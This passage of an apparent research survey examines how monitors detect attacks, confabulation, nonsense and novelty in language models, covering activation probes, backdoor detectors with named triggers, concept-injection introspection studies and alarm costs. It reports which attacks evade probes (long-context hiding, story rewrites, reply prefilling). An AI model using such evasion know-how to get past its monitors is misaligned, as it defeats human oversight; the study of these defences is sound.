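No score was best in every case. Both entropies did worse when ambiguous questions were included. Stated confidence did better on these questions for Gemma and Qwen but worse on questions with several answers.

The errors go in opposite directions. If a question has $N$ equally good answers and the model gives each a probability of $1/N$, every correct answer has a surprisal of $\log N$, so the model appears not to know the answer. When a question is ambiguous, a model often settles on one interpretation and repeats the same answer, so it appears to know the answer even though the question is missing a detail. The dataset separates the three causes, but none of the scores was designed to identify them, and Goloburda and colleagues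 did not test whether several scores together could.

### What a perfect split could separate

Suppose a monitor could measure both kinds of uncertainty without error. For nonsense and novelty, it would measure uncertainty about the next token of the input, and for confabulation, uncertainty about the answer. The definitions suggest this pattern:

| Condition | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|
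| Random characters | High | Low once the model has learned that they are random |
| Endlessly repeated text | Low | Low |
| Novelty | Depends on the text | High where the model lacks knowledge |
| Confabulated answer to a clear question | Low | High |
| Attack | Depends on the text | Depends on the text |

The split could therefore distinguish novelty from random text of a familiar kind, and an invented answer from one of several valid answers. Novelty and confabulation would both have high epistemic uncertainty, so a monitor would need to record whether the uncertainty was about the input or the answer. Repeatable confabulations would still be hard to detect in practice, because if every member of an ensemble learned the same misconception, they would all agree and the formula would give an epistemic uncertainty near zero.

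Splitting uncertainty by its cause does not identify intent. An optimised attack string may have the same uncertainty as random tokens, and a fluent attack may have the same uncertainty as an ordinary request. If a model receives exactly the same text from its user and from a thief, its predictions and both kinds of uncertainty are the same.

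## Trained detectors that read many signals

Splitting uncertainty by its cause gives a monitor two numbers, but a language model computes thousands of activations for every token. A detector trained on labelled examples can use all of them, or combine them with scores such as surprisal and entropy. It can separate inputs that no single score distinguishes, as long as it can learn the difference from its training examples.

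### Directions and distances

A distance score ignores direction, as an invented example with two activations shows. Ordinary inputs scatter around (0, 0), attacks around (4, 0) and novel inputs around (0, 4), each with a standard deviation of 1 in both activations. Attacks and novel inputs lie equally far from ordinary ones, so distance separates them no better than chance (AUROC 0.5). But the first activation minus the second is about 4 for an attack and −4 for a novel input, which separates them almost perfectly.

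The simplest probe computes a weighted sum of the activations and compares it with a threshold. The weights it learns depend on which groups its training data contain:

| Training data (invented example) | Rule for flagging | Ordinary inputs flagged | Attacks flagged | Novel inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks against ordinary inputs | First activation above 2 | 2.3% | 97.7% | 2.3% |
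| Anything unusual against ordinary inputs | Sum above 2 | 7.9% | 92.1% | 92.1% |
| Attacks against novel inputs | First minus second above 0 | 50% | 99.8% | 0.2% |

A probe trained to find "anything unusual" again fails to separate attacks from novelty, even though the activations contain enough information to do so. The probe trained on attacks and ordinary inputs seems to avoid this problem only because novel inputs happen to lie in a different direction from attacks. If novel inputs were centred on (3.2, 2.4), also at a distance of 4, the same probe would flag 88% of them. The developer would discover this only by testing the probe on novel inputs, because its training data contain none.

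### Training a probe

To train a probe, a developer collects prompts and labels each one, for example 1 for an attack and 0 for a harmless prompt. The developer then runs them through the language model and saves the activations from one layer, often near the middle. If a prompt has $n$ tokens with activation vectors $x_1, \dots, x_n$, a linear probe computes

$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w \cdot x_j + b, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

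where $p$ is the estimated probability that the prompt is an attack. Training adjusts the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ to reduce the average loss over all prompts. With label $y$, the loss for one prompt is

$$-\,y \log p - (1-y)\log(1-p)$$

An attack with $p = 0.9$ has a loss of 0.11, and one with $p = 0.1$ has a loss of 2.30. The language model itself doesn't change.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes in this way to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained 100 copies of each probe from different random starting weights and kept the one that did best on separate validation data. Running a probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as having a language model judge each prompt, because the language model computes the activations anyway.

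### Three classifiers under one name

*Exposing the Ghost in the Transformer* describes AbnorDetector, a method for detecting jailbreaks, hallucinations and backdoors. A backdoor is a trigger that someone plants during training to make a model misbehave later. The triggers in these experiments were "BadMagic" and "Discussing OpenAI".

AbnorDetector has two versions, both based on activations at the last token of the input. One uses the activation values themselves, and the other counts how many activations in each layer exceed a threshold, such as 0.2.

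Both versions use only selected layers. The researchers average a layer's features over normal examples to get $F_N$ and over abnormal examples to get $F_A$, then compute the cosine similarity:

$$\cos(F_N, F_A) = \frac{F_N \cdot F_A}{\lVert F_N \rVert \, \lVert F_A \rVert}$$

They keep the layers where the two averages differ most in direction, choosing separately for the attention and feedforward parts. Llama 2 7B has 32 layers, so keeping half of each part's layers gives only 32 counts per input.

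The reported average accuracies across four Llama and Gemma models are 97.43% for jailbreaks, 82.69% for hallucinations and 91.96% for backdoors. The jailbreak and backdoor figures match those of the version that uses only counts. The version with activation values did better, averaging about 99.5% on jailbreaks and 99.8% on backdoors. Its average on hallucinations was between 88% and 92%, depending on the model.

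The three accuracies come from three separately trained classifiers, each of which outputs only "normal" or "abnormal". The researchers did not test any classifier on the other two problems. Their only test of transfer applied the jailbreak classifier to two further collections of jailbreaks. The version with activation values classified 91% to 100% of these correctly, while the version with counts fell as low as 71% on one collection. A monitor could run all three classifiers and record which one raised the alarm, but this would identify the condition only if each classifier rarely reacted to the others' targets.

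The classifier may also have learned shortcuts from its training data. All the harmless prompts in the jailbreak experiment came from one collection of instructions, Alpaca-GPT4. One of the four groups of attacks used a fixed template, and the researchers attribute its high detection rate to that template. A classifier that had only learned to recognise the template would have scored just as well on those attacks.

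To test hallucination detection, the researchers attached prepared correct and false answers to questions. Accuracy was mostly above 85% on three question sets that supplied relevant background knowledge. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions and come without such background, accuracy was little better than guessing with the counts and reached 68% with the activation values. The researchers suggest the background makes a false answer's conflict with the facts more obvious. The classifier may be better at finding contradictions than at finding misconceptions a model learned in training, which the model is likely to repeat.

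### Unfamiliar text and confabulation as noise

*EigenTrack* goes further in merging conditions, because it looks for the same drift towards noise in made-up answers and unfamiliar text. As a model writes, the detector collects the activations for the most recent tokens and computes the eigenvalues of their covariance matrix. These numbers measure how much the activations vary along their main directions. For pure noise with variance $\sigma^2$, random matrix theory predicts that nearly all eigenvalues lie between

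$$\lambda_- = \sigma^2(1-\sqrt{q})^2 \quad\text{and}\quad \lambda_+ = \sigma^2(1+\sqrt{q})^2$$

where $q$ is the number of activations divided by the number of tokens. If $\sigma^2 = 1$ and $q = 0.25$, the limits are 0.25 and 2.25, so an eigenvalue of 6 would indicate structure. The detector summarises the eigenvalues with 22 statistics, including their distance from the noise prediction, and a small network tracks how these change over time.

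In separate tests against normal data on seven models, the best version of this network had AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.94 for hallucinations and 0.85 to 0.96 for OOD text. Neither test compared made-up answers with correct answers to unfamiliar questions, and the detector has only two possible outputs.

The test data make it hard to know what the detector learned. To produce hallucinations, the researchers paired a passage with an unrelated question, while the factual examples had a question that fitted the passage. The detector may have learned to recognise this mismatch instead of the hallucination. For out-of-distribution text, they compared everyday questions with questions about European law, which the detector could have told apart just by recognising legal language.

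The detector was also trained on labelled data, unlike the simpler OOD scores in the comparison. Even with these labels and 22 statistics, its AUROC for LLaMa 7B was only 0.004 higher than that of cosine distance (0.924 compared with 0.920).

### What each signal adds

Tong and colleagues tested more directly whether combining signals helps. Their detector, HaluNet, uses the average surprisal and entropy of an answer and the activations from one middle layer. A small network scans the activations for local patterns along the answer, and another step sets each signal's weight. A language model with access to the reference answers labeled the training data.

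Three people then checked answers from the test sets, leaving 284 with clear labels. The AUROCs for finding wrong answers were:

| Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Surprisal | 0.60 |
| Average token entropy | 0.74 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.76 |
| Simple linear classifier on the same features as HaluNet | 0.84 |
| HaluNet | 0.87 |

Most of the improvement over entropy came from training a classifier on several features, since even the simple linear one reached 0.84. Of the 20% of answers HaluNet rated riskiest, 96.5% were wrong, about twice the overall error rate.

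Tong and colleagues also trained versions of HaluNet on fewer signals. Versions with activations consistently beat those with only surprisal or entropy, and adding either score to the activations often helped a little. The scores may help because the layers after the chosen one also affect the output probabilities, so surprisal and entropy contain information that a middle layer lacks.

HaluNet transferred fairly well between three sets of factual questions in English. On Llama 3 8B's answers to TriviaQA, HaluNet's AUROC was 0.92 after training on the same dataset and 0.89 to 0.90 after training on either of the others. The largest drop was from 0.89 to 0.82, for Qwen3 14B. All three sets contain answerable questions or accept short factual answers, whereas Chauhan's probe, trained on trivia, failed on questions with no known answer. HaluNet ranks answers by risk but doesn't identify the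 cause of an error.

### A direction for unfamiliar names

Better evidence that activations can represent a specific cause comes from Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions $d_j$ chosen from a large dictionary:

$$x \approx b + \sum_j a_j d_j$$

Most of the strengths $a_j$ are zero for any given token, which makes it easier to work out what each direction represents.

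The researchers asked two Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, songs and cities. They called a name known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got them all wrong. In each category, they compared how often each direction was active on known and unknown names. They then chose the direction whose worst result across the four categories was best.

One direction was active mainly on known names and another mainly on unknown ones. The second was active on "Wilson Brown", an invented player, and on "Michael Joordan", a misspelling. It was also more active on the titles of songs released after the models' training data ended.

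Ferrando and colleagues then changed the strength of these directions while the model was running. Strengthening the "unknown" direction made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B refuse nearly every question, including one about a well-known player. Strengthening the "known" direction made it invent facts about Wilson Brown, whom it otherwise declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Since changing these directions changes the model's behaviour, they can't just be accidental markers of the dataset.

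An unknown name is a form of novelty, though, and doesn't always lead to confabulation, because the model may decline to answer. A monitor could use the "unknown" direction to detect one common cause of made-up answers before the model writes anything, but it would still have to check the answer.

Ferrando and colleagues separately looked for directions that predicted errors when the model did answer. The best one in the chat version of Gemma 2B had an AUROC of 0.73. It was also active on news text about undisclosed facts, such as the cause of a fire that was still under investigation. An alarm based on it could therefore fail to distinguish a model's lack of knowledge from an accurate report that something is unknown. The researchers did not test either kind of direction on attacks or random characters.

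### Changing the language

Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026), in *CrossHallu*, tested whether a detector trained in one language works in another. They used 772 questions from TruthfulQA in English and Arabic, so the topics stayed the same. Their detector measured how activations and attention changed between layers, along with token probabilities. Its AUROCs for finding wrong answers from six models were:

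| Model | Arabic test, trained on Arabic | Arabic test, trained on English | English test, trained on English | English test, trained on Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 7B | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| SILMA 9B | 0.79 | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Aya 23 8B | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.57 |

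Changing the language made almost no difference for Phi-4-mini, but it made SILMA's detector slightly worse than guessing. Alansari and colleagues suggest that multilingual models represent the two languages more similarly than models built mainly for Arabic do. But Aya is also multilingual, and its detector's score on English answers fell from 0.83 to 0.57 when it was trained on Arabic ones. Each test had only about 200 answers, so small differences may be due to chance.

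The difficulty may be greater in practice than the table shows. The researchers rescaled the features separately for each language in the cross-language tests, because token probabilities were generally lower in Arabic. A deployed monitor could do this only after collecting enough answers in the new language.

Detectors had mixed results when trained on one Arabic question set and tested on another. For Aya, a detector trained on the translated TruthfulQA scored 0.86 on HalluScore, compared with 0.80 for one trained on HalluScore. For ALLaM, a detector trained on HalluScore scored 0.44 on the translated TruthfulQA, compared with 0.65 for one trained on the translated TruthfulQA.

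### Long prompts and disguised attacks

Kramár and colleagues trained most of the Gemini probes on short prompts and conversations, then tested them on harmful requests hidden in prompts with hundreds of thousands of tokens of code. The linear probe that averages over all tokens missed 99.13% of these attacks. An attention probe, which learns to give some tokens more weight, missed 87.88%.

Averaging over a long text hides a short passage, as it does in a perplexity filter. The researchers instead chose a design that computes a weighted average in every window of ten tokens and keeps the highest, which reduced the share of missed attacks to 3.03%.

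As with windowed perplexity, taking the highest score can create false alarms on long harmless texts. One probe that used the highest-scoring single tokens caught every long attack but flagged 44% of the long harmless prompts, compared with 1.2% for the selected design.

The table compares the averaging probe and the selected one with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which received the same prompts with instructions to classify them:

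| Test | Averaging probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless coding prompts flagged | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks spread over several messages missed | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks altered with known jailbreaks missed | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

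The selected probe handled known jailbreaks well, although its training data contained none. It did much worse when another model had rewritten the attack as part of a story. Changing the probe's design solved the problem of length but didn't fix its weakness on these rewritten attacks.

The harmless security questions partly test whether the probe can identify attacks, because they share a topic with them. One asks how the 2017 Equifax breach exploited a software flaw. The selected probe flagged such questions almost ten times as often as ordinary coding prompts, even though its training data included similar questions labelled harmless, so its score still partly reflects the topic. Kramár and colleagues did not test garbled text or rare languages separately, so these results don't show how often the probe would mistake nonsense or novelty for a cyberattack.

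### The condition or the dataset?

A detector can score well by recognising which dataset an example came from. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested this with linear probes on 18 datasets of attacks and harmless prompts. It compared ordinary cross-validation, where examples from every dataset appear in both the training and test data, with leaving one whole dataset out of training and testing on it.

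Ordinary cross-validation gave AUROCs that were 0.080 to 0.165 higher, depending on the language model. The gap in accuracy ranged from 1 to 25 percentage points across datasets. Another classifier identified which dataset a prompt came from with 96.6% accuracy. Of the probes' most important sparse-autoencoder features, 28% to 44% were shortcuts that depended on the dataset.

*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion about probes for malicious input. Simple methods based on short word sequences performed about as well as the probes. In controlled experiments, the probes relied on the phrasing of instructions and on trigger words instead of harmful meaning. Such a probe could flag a harmless question that contains an alarming word and miss a harmful request that is phrased unusually.

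This is a serious problem for AbnorDetector's and EigenTrack's results, because both took their normal and abnormal examples from different sources in at least one test. It doesn't mean trained detectors learn only style. The Gemini probe caught nearly all the long attacks after training only on shorter text, and the experiments with unknown names changed the model's behaviour directly. But high accuracy on a test set that resembles the training data can't show how much of a detector's success comes from the condition itself.

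None of these studies trained a detector on one of the four conditions and counted its alarms on the other three, and none published a confusion matrix (a table of true against predicted labels) for all four. Adding an "other" label would not fill this gap, since Li and colleagues found that such a label worked only for things resembling its training examples.

Even a confusion matrix could be misleading if each condition came from a single dataset, because a classifier could then identify the condition by recognising its source. The 96.6% result suggests this is easy. A better test would use several sources for each condition and keep at least one out of training. It would also need to include harmless text with similar topics, languages and lengths, and report unstable and repeatable confabulations separately.

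## Whether models can say what is wrong inside them

Probes and thresholds are external checks on a model's activations. The model's later layers also process those activations, so a developer could ask the model whether anything is wrong instead of using a detector. This would help identify an anomaly only if the model had its own anomaly signal and could describe the anomaly correctly.

### Concept injection

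To check the model's answer, researchers need to know what is happening inside it. *Concept injection* gives them a known disturbance to ask about. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, introduced the method with Anthropic's Claude models. Lindsey asked a model to "Tell me about" a word such as "bread", recorded the activations just before the reply, and subtracted the average for other words. The result is a vector $v_c$ that represents the concept. Lindsey then added it to the activations $h$ at one layer during an unrelated conversation, with strength $\alpha$:

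$$h' = h + \alpha\, v_c$$

Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts", then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. The prompt was the same with and without an injection, so it could not reveal the answer. But if the model mentioned the concept first, it could infer the injection from its own reply. Lindsey therefore counted a trial as a success only if the model coherently reported an injection before mentioning the concept, and then named the concept correctly.

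Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer, two thirds of the way through the network. The publicly released models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, though the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. Weak injections often went unreported, and strong ones disrupted the reply. With a strong "vegetables" vector, for example, the model wrote that "fruits and vegetables are good for me".

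The model also reported some injections that had no clear meaning. Random vectors had to be larger to have any effect, and even then it reported only 9 out of 100. Reversed concept vectors worked about as well as normal ones, although the words the model named for them followed no pattern. Lindsey notes that a model might detect only that a state is unusual in its context, and not what the state contains. The model would then be computing its own anomaly signal, in the sense used here.

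A deployed monitor can't tell the model what kind of fault to expect. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, it answered yes in 20% of trials without an injected concept and 42% of trials with one. Only 2 of the 50 replies with an injected concept suggested that the model had recognised it.

### Detection without identification

Lindsey's success rate doesn't show how often a model reports an injection but names the wrong concept. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) measured separately whether models could detect an injection and whether they could name the concept. They injected 821 concepts into two large open models at various layers and strengths, running 61,575 trials on Qwen3 235B and 26,272 on Llama 3.1 405B.

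| Model | Injections reported, lowest to highest layer average | Concept named correctly, lowest to highest layer average | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 3.6% to 53.9% | 1.3% to 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4.3% to 31.7% | 0.7% to 12.9% | 0 of 50 |

When the models named the wrong concept, they mostly repeated the same few words. Qwen named a specific wrong concept 4,733 times, and 3,542 of these guesses (75%) were "apple". "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21%. Excluding "apple", Qwen's wrong guesses were still more pleasant and more concrete than the injected concepts, with an average concreteness of 4.06 compared with 3.70 on a five-point scale. Llama's wrong guesses were also more pleasant and more concrete than the injected concepts, and they were words in more common use.

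If the models had partial access to the concept, their wrong guesses should have been related to it, just as someone who half-recognised "trumpets" might say "music". Lederman and Mahowald found no such relationship and concluded that detection is *content-agnostic*, meaning that the model can detect that something is unusual but can't reliably identify what it is. They attribute the correct guesses to the injection itself, which makes the model more likely to mention the concept.

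Three further experiments support this separation. In the first, Lederman and Mahowald replaced the model's earlier reply, "Ok", with the concept word. This raised correct naming by up to 17.7 percentage points in Qwen but detection by at most 11.4. In the second, they stopped the injection before the model began its reply. Detection hardly changed, but the model mentioned the concept much less often when the injection had been in a later layer. In the third, wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into the reply, while correct names appeared after 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer. Many replies showed from the first word whether the model had detected anything.

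Some of the detections may reflect a bias toward answering yes. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) found that injection made a model more likely to answer yes to any question, including questions about impossible facts. Lederman and Mahowald found little evidence of such a general bias in Qwen, but they found a bias on questions that resembled the original prompt. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say so about itself. At one of the better settings, it reported in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands. It answered yes to the real question more often than that, so the bias doesn't explain the whole effect.

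### How much information about the concept survives

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) used a different test in *Latent Introspection* and found more information about the concept. They worked mainly with Qwen2.5-Coder 32B. Like other language models, it stores intermediate results for earlier tokens and reuses them. They injected a concept by adding a vector while the model processed the first exchange of a conversation, then removed the vector before asking about it. Any sign of the injection therefore had to come from the stored results.

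They measured the probability of "yes" directly instead of sampling replies. With the question alone, this probability was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. They then added a document explaining how a model could have access to its earlier states. The probability with an injection rose to 39.9%, while the false alarm rate, which is the probability without an injection, rose only to 0.8%.

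To test identification, they gave the model a shuffled, numbered list of nine concepts and compared its choices with the truth. They measured the *mutual information* between the injected concept $X$ and the choice $Y$, which is how much knowing the choice reduces uncertainty about the concept:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$$

With nine equally likely concepts and logarithms to base 2, perfect identification would give $\log_2 9 = 3.17$ bits. The document raised the result from 0.61 to 1.05 bits, which is a third of the maximum. The last column converts the remaining uncertainty into an equivalent number of equally likely concepts:

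| Condition | Information, in bits | Equivalent number of concepts left |
|---|---|---|
| Pure guessing | 0 | 9 |
| Question alone | 0.61 | 5.9 |
| With the document | 1.05 | 4.3 |
| Best of 24 prompts | 1.66 | 2.8 |
| Perfect identification | 3.17 | 1 |

Even with the best prompt, success varied by concept. The model picked "programming" almost every time and "death" 89% of the time, but never picked "cats" or "bread".

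The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Choosing from a list is easier than naming a concept freely, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used the logit lens to read many of the choices from layers before the last. Both the probability of "yes" and the information about the concept peaked a few layers before the end and then fell, so the model's reply contained less information about the concept than its activations did. Lederman and Mahowald object that such readings show only that the injected concept persists in the activations, not that the model recognises it, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit.

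The wording of the prompt mattered so much that no single detection rate describes the model. Average accuracy on trials with and without an injection ranged from 42% to 84% across 24 prompts, while guessing would give 50%. The best prompt asked vaguely whether some concept seemed salient and included meaningless filler text. The document about introspection lowered accuracy in Llama 3.3 70B from 75% to 38%. Qwen 32B did about as well when the prompt falsely said that researchers had retrained its weights, which suggests that it could not tell what kind of change they had made.

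### How different injections lead to the same answer

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces how Gemma 3 27B detects an injection. The researchers used a network similar to a sparse autoencoder to split the computation in the feedforward parts into features, each of which responds to a particular pattern. They found two groups of features that work in sequence:

1. In the layers just after the injection, the vector activates some of a very large number of "evidence carriers". Each responds to certain directions, and responds more strongly as the injection gets stronger.
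2. The evidence carriers suppress "gate" features in later layers, which are active by default and push the answer towards "No".
3. Once enough gates are suppressed, the model can answer "Yes".

The researchers tested this by changing the gates directly. When they reset the gates to their normal values during an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the gate values from an injected run into an ordinary one, the model reported an injection up to 25% of the time, although there was none.

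Naming the concept depends mostly on components other than the gates. To test naming separately, the researchers made the model begin by saying that it had detected a thought. Resetting the gates then lowered the rate of correct naming only from 57.7% to 46.2%.

This circuit could explain how a model detects an anomaly without identifying it. Different concepts activate different evidence carriers, but these carriers act on a shared set of gates. If "bread" and "justice" suppress the gates equally, the gates' activity can't show which concept suppressed them, just as a perplexity score can't show why a prompt was improbable. Information about which concept it was can still reach the answer by another path, but the yes-or-no decision doesn't require it.

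Whether a model reports a fault also depends on its training. Gemma without chat training reported an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. In another model, OLMo, false alarms fell to nearly zero only after training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Removing the direction in Gemma's activations that controls refusals raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. Changing how readily a model refuses requests could therefore also change how often it reports a fault.

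Models can sometimes report where a concept was injected. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, injected a concept at one of ten tokens and asked three models to choose the position or answer "none". The models chose the correct position in 44% to 66% of trials on average, compared with 10% by guessing among the positions. They wrongly reported a position in 11% to 37% of trials without an injection. The researchers used only the 300 concepts that worked best in a preliminary test, so accuracy would probably be lower for arbitrary concepts.

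### Injections and unusual prompts

Most of these experiments compared trials with an injection to trials with nothing unusual. This measures detection, and has the same weakness as testing a perplexity filter only on optimised strings and ordinary English. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) added a third condition, a prompt that insists on a topic with lines such as "You are obsessed with" followed by a concept. This condition changed no activations, so a model that specifically recognised injections should not have reported one.

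When Gemma 3 27B could choose only between an injection and nothing, it reported an injection for 48.5% of the obsessive prompts, 10.9% of the real injections and none of the ordinary prompts. The researchers then let models choose "prompt manipulation" as well. Llama 3.1 70B gave these answers with one of the two wordings they tried:

| What the researchers did | Answered "nothing" | Answered "injection" | Answered "prompt manipulation" |
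|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66% | 12% | 22% |
| Injected a concept | 22% | 40% | 38% |
| Manipulated the prompt | 55% | 17% | 28% |

Singh and colleagues conclude that the models cannot reliably distinguish the two interventions and may be responding to irregularity in general. The table shows that the answers are unreliable but contain some information. Llama was right 45% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing, and answered "injection" more than twice as often for real injections as for manipulated prompts. This advantage may be slightly inflated, because the researchers reported the injection settings that worked best. With the other wording, Llama was close to chance.

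Models can also misreport an injected concept as part of the input. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) reports that a vision-language model often described an injected concept as visible in the picture.

Many models don't report injections at all. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, tested eight open models with up to 15 billion parameters and found that their answers distinguished altered runs from unaltered ones no better than chance (AUROC 0.50). Yet a linear probe detected the changes with 75% and 96% accuracy in the two models where Ferrara had calibrated the strength of the changes, so the information was present. One model always gave the same yes-or-no answer but stated lower confidence after an intervention, which gave an AUROC of 0.65. A model fine-tuned for the task detected changes almost perfectly, even in directions absent from its training. *All Quiet on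 the Neural Front* (2026) similarly found that an injected "pain" state changed a model's behaviour and could be decoded from its activations, but that the model hardly ever reported it more often than in matched controls.

None of these detection rates applies directly to attacks, nonsense, novelty or confabulation. An injected vector is added artificially and doesn't follow from the text, whereas a jailbreak or a page of random characters produces activations through the model's normal computation. A confabulation can arise without outside disturbance. Lindsey warns that injection puts models in an unnatural setting and that it's unclear how the results carry over to normal use. The obsessive prompts come closest to a real input, but they are neither nonsense nor attempts to make the model break its rules. A direct test would be to ask a model the same open question about examples of all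 four conditions and record whether it reports a problem and what explanation it gives.

### Surprise and the model's own text

Models also compute a signal of how unexpected ordinary text is. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) found activations in Llama 3.1 70B that track the surprisal of the token the model has just read, measured against its own earlier prediction. Pushing the activations towards the high-surprisal pattern raised the entropy of the next prediction, and pushing them towards the low-surprisal pattern reduced it.

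They also measured this effect without changing any activations. They took a fixed text, added one token with surprisal $S$, and compared the model's entropy before ($H$) and after ($H'$). The relative change was roughly

$$\frac{H' - H}{H} \approx a\,\frac{S - H}{H} + \beta$$

The sensitivity $a$ was similar for web text and chat. The constant $\beta$ was close to zero for web text but strongly negative for chat, where entropy fell even after a token that was exactly as surprising as expected. For example, with the invented values $a = 0.2$, $H = 1$ and $S = 2$, a surprising token raises entropy by 20% if $\beta = 0$ but lowers it by 10% if $\beta = -0.3$.

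The meaning of an entropy threshold depends on whose text the model is reading. Across several families of chat models, entropy was three to four times lower on a model's own text than on other text. For Llama 3.1 70B, the median was 0.02 on its own chat replies and 1.74 on web pages. A threshold of 1 would flag almost none of the tokens in those replies but more than half of those on the web pages.

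The web pages also differed in format and subject, so G. and Lindsey had five chat models read one another's answers to the same 20 questions. Each model's entropy was lowest on its own answers. The gap was 0.1 to 0.4 for models with around 70 billion parameters and almost zero for those with around 2 billion. The version of Llama without chat training showed hardly any gap.

An operator who set a threshold using a model's own replies could therefore get false alarms when the model read an email or another model's answer. The same problem arises when researchers test confabulation detectors on prepared answers, as Yang and colleagues did. A threshold chosen using such answers may be too high for errors that the model writes itself.

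Attackers sometimes insert text into a model's reply as if the model had written it, because a compliant opening can lead the model to continue with a forbidden answer. G. and Lindsey found that a model recognises such text through a mechanism other than the surprise signal. They asked Llama 3.1 70B to think of a food, inserted "Haggis is" at the start of its answer, and later asked whether someone had inserted the beginning. On this and four similar tasks, the model gave the correct answer a probability of 56% to 99%.

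They then replaced the stored results for the user's question with those for a question specifically about haggis. The probability that the model reported the insertion fell below 1% on four tasks and to 16% on the fifth, although the visible text had not changed. This suggests that the model compares the reply with a stored record of what it had intended to say.

G. and Lindsey tested whether this comparison uses the surprise signal by splitting the effect of the replacement into two parts. The part along the directions for surprise and entropy did not change the model's answer, while the remainder reproduced the full effect. A monitor that tracks entropy and one that queries the model about inserted text would therefore use different signals, and might give different results for the same reply.

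## What merged alarms cost

If neither the score nor the model can name the condition behind an alarm, the operator has to respond to every alarm in the same way. This would be harmless if all four conditions called for the same response, but they don't:

| Condition | Suitable response | What a wrong response costs |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | Block it or pass it to a reviewer | Answering may do the harm the attacker wanted. Asking for a rewording gives the attacker another try. |
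| Nonsense | Ask the sender to rephrase or resend | Answering wastes computation. Blocking leaves an honest user with a corrupted file and no explanation. |
| Novelty | Answer with care | Blocking shuts out honest people, often the same ones every time. |
| Confabulation | Look the fact up or abstain | Passing the answer on spreads a false statement. Asking the user to rephrase may only produce another guess. |

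Suppose that $n_k$ alarms come from condition $k$, and that response $a$ costs $C(a,k)$ each time. An operator who can tell the conditions apart chooses the cheapest response for each one. An operator who can't has to choose a single response for all of them, at an extra cost of

$$\min_a \sum_k n_k\, C(a,k) \;-\; \sum_k n_k \min_a C(a,k)$$

The extra cost is zero only if one response is the cheapest for every condition that sets off the alarm.

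### An example with 100,000 requests

The table below assumes 100,000 requests and uses the invented flag rates from the discussion of what one number can distinguish. It also adds a stricter threshold of 3.

| Condition | Requests | Flagged at a threshold of 2 | Flagged at a threshold of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98,000 | 2,230 | 132 |
| Novelty | 1,500 | 750 | 238 |
| Nonsense | 300 | 293 | 252 |
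| Unstable confabulation | 150 | 24 | 3 |
| Fluent attack | 40 | 1 | 0 |
| Optimised-string attack | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Total | 100,000 | about 3,300 | about 635 |

At a threshold of 2, only 11 of the 3,300 alarms are attacks, or one in 300. The monitor misses 39 of the 50 attacks and 126 of the 150 confabulations. Two thirds of the alarms come from ordinary requests, because there are 98,000 of them and 2.3% trigger a false alarm.

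A threshold of 3 removes most of those false alarms. But more than three quarters of the remaining alarms come from nonsense or novelty, which really are unusual, and the monitor still misses about 41 attacks and 147 confabulations. To catch half of the fluent attacks, the operator would have to lower the threshold to 0, which would raise about 51,000 alarms.

Suppose the operator can either block every flagged request or ignore the alarms. At a threshold of 2, blocking stops 11 attacks but turns away about 3,000 honest, meaningful requests. Blocking is therefore worthwhile only if answering an attack does more than about 275 times as much harm as turning away an honest request. If it does only 100 times as much, the operator does better to ignore the alarms. At a threshold of 3, the break-even ratio falls to about 40, but more attacks go unflagged.

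If people reviewed every alarm at two minutes each, they would spend about 110 hours and find 11 attacks. The example also leaves out repeatable confabulations, which would score about the same as correct answers on a signal like semantic entropy. Including them would add many misses and few alarms.

### The precedent in network security

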